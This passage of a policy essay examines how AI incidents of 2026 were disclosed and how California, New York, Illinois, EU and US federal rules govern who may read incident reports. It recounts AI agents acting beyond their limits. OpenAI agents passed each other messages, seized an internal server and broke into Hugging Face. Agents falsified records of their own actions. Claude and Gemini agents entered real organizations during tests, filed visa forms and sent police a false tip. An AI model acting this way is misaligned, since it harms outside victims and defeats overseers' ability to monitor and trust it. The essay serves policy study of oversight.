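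The breach laws are the closest parallel to AI incident reporting, because they often require a company to announce a theft that nobody else has noticed. Studies by Kesari and by Romanosky and colleagues found modest benefits even so, but they measured identity theft, not how many breaches companies concealed. A near miss in AI testing may also never come to light, whereas a stolen card number may eventually turn up in a fraud investigation.

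The evidence is therefore stronger for publishing what inspectors and auditors find than for publishing a developer's own account in full. A regulator could test the effect of publishing developers' full accounts by running the random log audits suggested earlier before and after it began publishing them. If the audits found fewer incidents, publication would be improving safety. If they found just as many incidents but developers reported a smaller share of them, publication would be discouraging developers from reporting.

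## Who was told about the AI agent incidents of 2026, and when

Until a regulator runs such a test, the incidents of 2026 are the best evidence of what AI developers do with bad news. In each, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) did something its developer hadn't intended. All of the incidents happened in training or testing, where outsiders see very little, so the developers usually had some choice about whom to tell.

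| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Affected organization learned | A government learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a server inside OpenAI | June 26–July 5 | June 27 (in part), July 5 | OpenAI was the one affected | Unknown | August 5, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | Noticed by itself before July 16; OpenAI owned up July 20 | By July 16, from Hugging Face | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
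| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10, by an email that staff saw on September 11 | Same email; prime minister's office about September 19 | September 23, from the prime minister |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Late July, from its testing contractor | Date unknown, from Google | Unknown | By September 18, from the Wall Street Journal, then Google |
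| Anthropic's Claude breaks into three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27, from Anthropic (two of the three) | Unknown | July 30, from Anthropic |
| Claude files US visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | Unknown | Early October, from Anthropic | Same notice | October 9, from Anthropic |
| Claude sends police a false tip | July 18 | Over two months later | October 7, from Anthropic | Same notice | October 9, from Anthropic |

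### Hugging Face published first

In *Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face (2026) announced on July 16 that it had caught an autonomous AI agent in its systems earlier that week. The company had also reported the incident to law enforcement, according to The Record, but it didn't know who the agent belonged to.

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives the rest of the timeline. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

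In that first announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Sources told Reuters that the company did not know until the attack was over, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Both accounts can be true, because the July 19 alert was OpenAI's own but came six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face's post. The best-known disclosure of the year is a weak example of a voluntary one, since Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI by July 20 and it would have been very risky for OpenAI to keep quiet.

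The case also shows that publication can reach an unidentified developer, which a confidential channel can't easily do. Hugging Face couldn't have privately warned the responsible developer because it didn't know who that was.

### What OpenAI added under pressure

OpenAI's first announcement was short. A week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem with contributions from OpenAI, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry were pressing OpenAI to say more. In the new bullet points, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and into a few more during other tests.

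On August 5, OpenAI executives gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the talk revealed that the agents had been leaving each other messages for months, and that OpenAI had apparently had a separate internal security incident on July 4.

The full report described the events before the break-in. On May 26 an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline, replaced it and let the tests resume on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered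 an earlier response".

These were near misses, and probably the most useful warnings of the year. We know about them only because a later event harmed somebody else. On July 6, OpenAI privately told the maker of the server software about a flaw. But other developers, whose agents might also have been passing notes, didn't hear about the note-passing until after the Hugging Face break-in.

### METR's six days inside OpenAI

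OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they learned. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted for one another. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

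In July, OpenAI first said that its models had broken in to get the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to find out how the test was scored. This matters for prevention because hiding only the answers would have left the agents' main reason for attacking in place.

The investigators also found that the agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts contained falsified passages. The falsified passages the investigators saw were all minor, but an auditor of developers' logs can't assume that an agent's transcript is accurate.

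OpenAI set terms that limited what the investigation could establish. It chose the period to be studied, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from July 7 or later. It excluded the earlier training incidents, the later attack on its own systems, and its own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators studied how the agents behaved, so they didn't check OpenAI's explanation of why its staff let the test continue on June 27. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out.

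OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what the investigators published, apart from a description of the terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred. Wijk and colleagues could say whether the removals mattered, and they wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

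OpenAI gave the investigators more access than the original terms required. It had planned a two-day visit, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them more data.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating the redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. So the worry about deterring voluntary disclosure affected an independent report before anyone had punished a company for disclosing. Investigators with a legal right to enter wouldn't need to worry about being invited back, though one could also take the footnote as a reason to go easy on companies that cooperate.

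### How one disclosure led to others

Anthropic started searching its test records on July 23 because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into the systems of a real organization, three organizations in all. In the worst case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests.

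Anthropic identified the incidents on July 24 and notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. Neither of the two organizations it managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic published its report on July 30.

Google's incidents also came from tests that Irregular ran. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini broke into three companies in May, and that similar incidents had involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A spokesperson for Irregular said that the same security issues caused these incidents and that the relevant labs had heard about them in late July. Since Anthropic contacted Irregular on July 27, Google probably learned of its incidents as a result of Anthropic's search. If so, Hugging Face's post led within about two weeks to the discovery of break-ins at several organizations with no connection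 to Hugging Face.

An earlier warning might have prevented some of the incidents. Anthropic's first incident was in April, a month before Google's. If Anthropic had noticed it then and told Irregular, Irregular could have fixed its tests before Gemini took them. Before the 1974 crash near Dulles, one airline's warning similarly never reached another, but in 2026 nobody had yet looked at the records that contained the warning.

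A confidential bulletin to the main developers could probably have prompted the same searches as OpenAI's public announcement. But the sender would have needed to know of everyone who ran similar tests, including contractors such as Irregular.

Google waited much longer than Anthropic to tell the public. It confirmed the incidents on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) complains that Google kept them quiet for months, which is slightly unfair if Google found out only in late July, about seven weeks before it confirmed them. Google told Sabin that it had contacted the affected companies but gave no date, so it may have told them promptly. Google may have thought the incidents were too minor to announce because Gemini stopped once it recognized that it had reached real companies.

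### An email to the wrong inbox

An agency called Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved data that wasn't public. The details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

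OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in at Services Australia by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI first told Services Australia by email on September 10, 29 days later. Between those dates, it published a long report on the lessons of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. In it, the company described what the model had done, said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the security flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. About a day and a half of the government's delay therefore came from OpenAI's choice of inbox, and most of the rest came from the government's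 own handling.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on September 23, saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI apologized six days later for the incident and its response to it, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Albanese replied that the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public. On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to face a parliamentary inquiry. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, describes the appearance as contrite. Kwon acknowledged that OpenAI should have alerted the government sooner and promised immediate reporting in future.

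Des Viranna, a consultant, objected in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* that these commitments came "only when a parliament asked for them". That is true of the commitments, but OpenAI sent the original email before anyone in Australia had noticed the breach. In government messages, officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. So the prime minister announcing it first doesn't show that OpenAI meant to hide it from the public. The 29 days are harder to defend. The full sequence of dates is public only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents.

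### Visa forms and a false tip

Anthropic's July search covered cybersecurity tests. Its models were also practicing ordinary tasks on websites, and some of those tasks went wrong in ways the search wouldn't have caught.

Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and perform tasks on random webpages. On July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

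Other Claude agents submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department's website. They did so after practice sites failed to load, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one form to May and 19 to August. Nobody had processed any of them when Anthropic found out. The agents therefore filed most of the forms after Anthropic had published its July report and urged other labs to check their own tests.

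Anthropic disclosed both incidents on October 9. It said it had briefed the White House on the cases involving US agencies and notified each agency. By then the government's attitude was changing. The White House had set up an AI task force on October 4, and Cross reports that it responded to the visa forms by telling companies that immediate disclosure of unauthorized agent behavior was "not optional". Disclosures after that date are therefore weaker evidence of what companies do voluntarily.

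### Did the companies come forward on their own?

The best argument that the developers disclosed these incidents voluntarily is that many of the affected organizations didn't know about them. Services Australia hadn't noticed the agent in its portal, and neither the Philadelphia police nor the two organizations Anthropic reached had detected anything. The developers could probably have kept quiet with little risk, but they came forward without any obvious promise of secrecy or immunity. After the uproar over Hugging Face, OpenAI published six more reports in September on what it called unexpected or concerning behavior.

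People who hold this view worry that if governments punish companies for what they disclose, the companies will say less. The 2026 timelines suggest a worse possibility, that companies will stop looking for incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its email after 83 days, and 54 of those had passed before it recorded the incident, though perhaps not all of them were avoidable. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest break-in, then three days to start notifying people. A developer that expects to be penalized for whatever it finds has a good reason not to review old test runs.

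Skeptics can reply that the developers looked only after someone else raised the alarm. Judging by the published dates, all these retrospective searches began after Hugging Face's post of July 16. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search, and Google confirmed its incidents after a newspaper had the story.

The most useful comparison is between Google and Anthropic, which had used the same contractor. Their models had made similar break-ins through similar flaws, and the companies apparently learned about the break-ins within days of each other. Anthropic voluntarily published within a week, while Google waited until the press reported the story.

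Anthropic also had something to gain from disclosing. Its report listed several ways its incidents were less serious than OpenAI's, and bad news does less damage to a company that discloses second. Telling the affected organizations and Irregular also made the story more likely to get out even if Anthropic didn't publish it. But Google was in much the same position and made a different choice, so these incentives don't fully explain who came forward.

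On balance, the skeptics are right about what started the searches, but developers did tell victims things they would otherwise not have known, as the companies' defenders say. Neither side has evidence on whether punishment would make companies say less, because none of these developers had to choose between disclosing with a penalty and disclosing without one. It would help to treat the delay separately from the incident. A government could penalize OpenAI for waiting 29 days after recording the Medicare breach without penalizing it for searching. A company that searched and told people promptly would then avoid the penalty, although one that expected to be slow might still prefer not to search.

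### Incidents missing from the sample

Any argument from these cases relies on a sample of incidents that became public. An incident that an outsider discovers tends to become public whatever the developer wants, but one that only the developer knows about becomes public only if the developer discloses it. We therefore can't work out how often developers disclose such incidents. A company that disclosed one in ten of its many hidden incidents would look the same as a company that had very few and disclosed them all.

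METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, according to The Decoder, though many may not have involved an outside system.

Victims can't be relied on to detect these incidents either. Of the five affected organizations whose awareness is on record, only Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and that intrusion involved some 700 agents over several days. A single agent that reads a few files is much easier to miss. One in five is probably too high an estimate of how often victims notice, because nobody can count the incidents that neither side has found.

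Developers could make the sample more informative by publishing how much they searched as well as what they found. From Anthropic's figure of 141,006 test runs, an outsider can calculate that about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. But that figure covers only the cybersecurity tests, and the police tip and the first visa form were already in the records of other tests.

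## Who may read AI incident reports under current rules

Developers mostly decided for themselves whom to tell about the incidents of 2026. Governments have since proposed tighter rules, but a developer could obey every AI incident law now in force without disclosing most such incidents to anyone outside a few government offices.

### California

California's law, usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

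- Someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

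A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger that one incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The first three categories therefore require actual harm. Late amendments narrowed some of the categories in this way (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

Mackenzie Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that a law with such a high reporting threshold mostly gives officials information they would already have. This also weakens the case for keeping the reports secret. In the earlier model of a company's choice, confidentiality matters most when an incident would otherwise stay hidden, and incidents that kill people usually become known anyway. Deception by an AI model is the main exception, because the developer may be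 the only one who knows about it.

The law requires incident reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, though it encourages reports about smaller ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that filled in a false tip on the Philadelphia police website, may well fall below that threshold.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES, the governor's emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, so neither begins if the developer never searches its records. OpenAI's 29-day wait after recording the Medicare breach would have missed the 15-day deadline if the breach had been reportable, but the 54 days before OpenAI recorded it wouldn't have counted.

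Members of the public can file reports too. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but the statute says only that it "may" review those from the public. An organization that finds a strange AI agent on its servers can report it to the state, with no assurance that anyone will read the report.

Cal OES and the attorney general may pass a developer's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list does not include the affected organization, other developers, independent researchers or foreign governments. Another provision restricts "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. It appears in a passage about risk assessments and may apply only to them, but a cautious official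 could read it as also covering incidents in a company's own tests.

The public, including journalists, can't get the reports through records requests because the law exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify such limits. The Legislature said that disclosing information in the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not argue that companies would report more, or more frankly, if their reports were confidential. Its stated reasons are much weaker once the developer has fixed the problem, but the exemption has no end date.

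From 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If few incidents meet the legal definition, the first summary may contain very little.

A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It faces the same maximum for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but they face no fine under this law if they don't. The Assembly committee notes that the maximum was $10 million before the late amendments.

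In the earlier worked example, where the chance of discovery was one in ten, the company would report without confidentiality only if the fine for concealment exceeded $46 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million. At the same odds, the expected fine is $100,000, about the assumed cost of preparing the report.

The state can also learn about a hidden incident from employees. The law gives special protections to employees who warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger or a violation, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections.

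### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law isn't meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company.

Nobody was hurt, so the breach could qualify only as deception by a model. Arnold and Llerena assessed it against that definition in July and found every part uncertain. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but little was then public about whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The breach happened during a test, but one meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was that the deception demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic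 risk, since the breach caused limited financial harm and fell far short of mass injury.

The evidence of deception became stronger on August 26, 16 days after Snow gave his answer, when the METR and Redwood investigators reported that agents had falsified records of their own actions. The falsified passages they saw were minor, and a lawyer could still reasonably doubt that they showed a higher risk of catastrophe, so the later evidence doesn't prove Snow wrong. But it shows a flaw in the law. Officials may need the results of an investigation to decide whether a company had to report the incident.

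State officials could argue about the definition in this case because the breach was already in the news. If nobody outside the company knows about an incident, the company's lawyers alone decide whether it meets the definition. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Until the first yearly summary appears, people outside government have no official count of the reports developers have filed, if any.

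Attorney General Rob Bonta has used his general powers to get more information. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that his office opened an investigation after the breach and then subpoenaed OpenAI. In November he sued the company, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given its poor security practices, according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. California therefore sued over a breach it had treated as too minor to require a report of a few paragraphs. If the case goes ahead, the public may learn more from the court file than from Cal OES.

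Other developers may conclude from the lawsuit that disclosing an incident is dangerous. But the lawsuit is weak support for that conclusion, because OpenAI could hardly have kept this breach hidden.

### What California may change

On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes by mid-November. One task was to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent break-ins, according to Kuang (2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). OpenAI has also asked the state to toughen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

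The agencies' plan came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says it calls for expanded incident reporting, independent safety testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order a dangerous model shut down. These are recommendations, so companies' reporting duties stay the same until lawmakers act.

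Expanding the definition of a critical safety incident would probably bring in many more reports, but it wouldn't by itself let more people read them. The public-records exemption covers any report of a critical safety incident, so if the Legislature only adds loss of control to the definition, the exemption will cover the new reports too. A developer that might have published an account of a break-in could then file it with Cal OES instead and say it had met its obligations. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to decide who may read the additional reports when they create the duty to file them.

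### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 both give developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. For a company operating in all three states, the shorter deadline will matter most. That deadline is demanding but feasible. Anthropic took three days to notify Irregular and the affected organizations after identifying the break-ins its models had committed in testing.

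A shorter deadline, however, does not require companies to report incidents outside the definition, and Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. The Hugging Face breach would have raised the same doubts in New York and Illinois as it did in California. Arnold and Llerena also criticize some state laws for limiting what officials can share about companies' internal use of models, since a state agency may lack both the expertise and the authority to act on a national security threat.

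All three laws also depend on the frontier developer knowing what its model did. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's new regulation, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads from device to device. When someone downloads a model and runs it privately, its developer may never see an incident, in which case a law aimed at the developer won't produce a report.

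### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible fixes to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is broader than California's, mainly because the harm doesn't have to be close to catastrophic, but it still leaves out near misses.

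The Act requires companies to report without undue delay, and the voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, notes that the code also requires signatories to watch for incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them, and keep the documentation for at least five years. These duties make it harder for a company to avoid discovering an incident, whereas California's law leaves discovery largely to the company.

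Under Article 78, officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Commission and member states can still share it with regulators in other countries under a confidentiality agreement. An American agency could therefore learn about an American company's incident from the Commission. People in the EU can request Commission documents under a general transparency regulation, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation.

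OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the AI policy research group GovAI, points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation after such a report, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. So the AI Office may learn exactly how the agents got out while another developer runs tests with the same weakness.

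It is also unclear how many such incidents the Act covers. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The main difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the European market. OpenAI's agents ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If a later incident involves only an unreleased model, its developer can argue that the exemption applies. The AI Office could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent's attack on a real company's servers makes a test fit that description. But the drafters were probably thinking of tests that companies meant to run in the real world, so the developer would have a serious argument.

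The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as "investigating" both companies, which is accurate in the ordinary sense but may suggest that the process is further along than the requests show. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand information from a developer to check whether it is complying, without first opening proceedings to impose a fine.

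A developer that ignores such a request, or answers it misleadingly, risks a much larger fine than it would in California. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, 300 times California's. If the company in the worked example expected a fine near that maximum, this would be more than enough to make it report without a promise of secrecy. No developer has yet tested whether the Commission would impose a fine that large.

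### The US federal government

The federal government has no comparable law. Instead, on October 9, after the visa forms, the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the demand.

The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A week later it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government can pressure a company without a statute, for example through its contracts, and few developers will want to defy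 the White House openly, but a company has less to fear if it thinks nobody will find out about an incident it doesn't report.

The task force has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The process will have to specify who gets the reports and whether anyone may share them. Because a defense official is designing it, some reports could end up classified, which would keep them from the public and most other developers.

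The day after Michael got the job, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the agencies want to separate a model that misbehaves on its own from one that somebody has manipulated.

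The practices also cover near misses, which the agencies define as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Under these definitions, a developer would report the Hugging Face breach and the visa forms. It would probably also report the agents that OpenAI staff saw exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May, well before the breach. This is the broadest definition, while the American rules with legal force have the narrowest, but companies follow the practices voluntarily.

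The agencies ask for much more than California's four items. They ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause, write an after-action report, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Hoefer warns that such a record would be very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew and when. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found lawyers telling companies not to write these kinds of documents after a cyberattack. Because the scheme is voluntary, a cautious lawyer can easily advise a company not to take part.

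Developers can report incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Journalists would probably have trouble getting these reports because of the *Critical Mass* ruling on information that companies volunteer. Even members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

California officials could also lose access to reports if developers follow a federal standard instead. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal law, regulation or even guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose the federal standard would comply with California law even if it sent the state nothing, but it would violate state law if it failed to meet that standard. A voluntary federal document could therefore become binding on companies that opted in.

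### Channels between companies and between countries

The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement under which members share information with each other. According to the Future of Life Institute, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers three subjects:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
- threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them
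- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

An agent's break-in at another company doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the second covers attacks on a model, not attacks by one. A member could describe the break-in as evidence of a dangerous capability, but that would leave out much of what other developers need to know, such as how the agent got out and why the monitors missed it.

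The Forum plays no part in mandatory reporting, and it warns governments against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. Keeping sharing separate from reporting duties would reassure a company that wants to warn a competitor before it has worked out its legal obligations, but it also means that competitors may learn of a dangerous failure before any government does. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The Future of Life Institute found that details of how members use the agreement were unclear, and it found no public evidence that xAI was systematically sharing such information with other companies.

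A newer proposal would include many more companies. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, a system for pooling reports of AI security incidents. The alliance has more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), and Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, links it to the chipmaker Nvidia. Participating organizations would run the exchange, and governments and standards bodies could join as "non-controlling observers". The exchange might eventually publish some findings and defensive advice if doing so is judged safe.

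Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former UN official whose CircleID article compared SAFE with NASA's reporting system, objects that only members would learn from each other's mistakes. People build and run AI systems wherever they can get models and computing power, so a weakness that only members understand will keep causing incidents elsewhere, some of which will eventually harm members too. He proposes keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public by default. Any exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it wouldn't alone decide what was safe to publish.

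There is a reasonable argument for some exclusivity, because a company that can get every lesson without joining has less reason to contribute its own reports. This is the collective action problem from the earlier model. Members could still get the technical details first, with a public version after a fixed delay. The delay would also give members time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. Accascina's time limits would allow this, but an exchange with no deadline could easily postpone publication forever.

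Nothing comparable yet exists between governments. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents on October 28, at a virtual meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. He argued that lessons from serious failures should not stay within one country or company. Developers whose incidents cross borders, as OpenAI's did in Australia, currently must deal with each government separately.

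### Who can read what

| Channel | Government | Other developers | Affected organization | Researchers and the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | The state; California may also pass reports to the federal government | No right to read reports | No right to read reports | In California, a yearly anonymized summary from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement | No routine sharing of lessons | No right to read reports | Document requests, which the Commission can refuse |
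| White House disclosure demand | Federal officials, through a process still under design | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | The three agencies, if the developer chooses to tell them | Only what the agencies or the developer pass on | Only what the agencies or the developer pass on | Only what the agencies or the developer publish |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Not a channel for mandatory reports | Members that signed | Only if it is a member | No right to read what members share |
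| Shared AI Findings Exchange (proposed) | Observers without control | Participants | Only if it participates | Possibly some findings and advice |

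## Who may read frontier AI risk assessments

Developers must submit risk assessments whether or not anything has gone wrong, so officials don't have to promise secrecy to get them. The argument for secrecy is that staff will write less frankly, or avoid tests that could embarrass the company, if outsiders will read the assessment.

Suppose a test has a one-in-five chance of revealing a weakness. Finding it early would save the company $3 million, but publishing it would cost $5 million in lost business. If the results stay private, the test is worth $0.6 million on average, ignoring what it costs to run. If the company has to publish them, it loses $0.4 million on average by running the test, so it doesn't run it.

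Without minimum standards, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a duty to report on risk assessments gives companies a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. That can happen even if only the regulator reads the results, since the regulator can also cause problems for the company. A regulator could prevent developers from skipping a test by requiring all of them to run it. Publication might sometimes help, because customers and researchers could see that one developer had left out a test its competitors ran.

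### What the law makes developers publish

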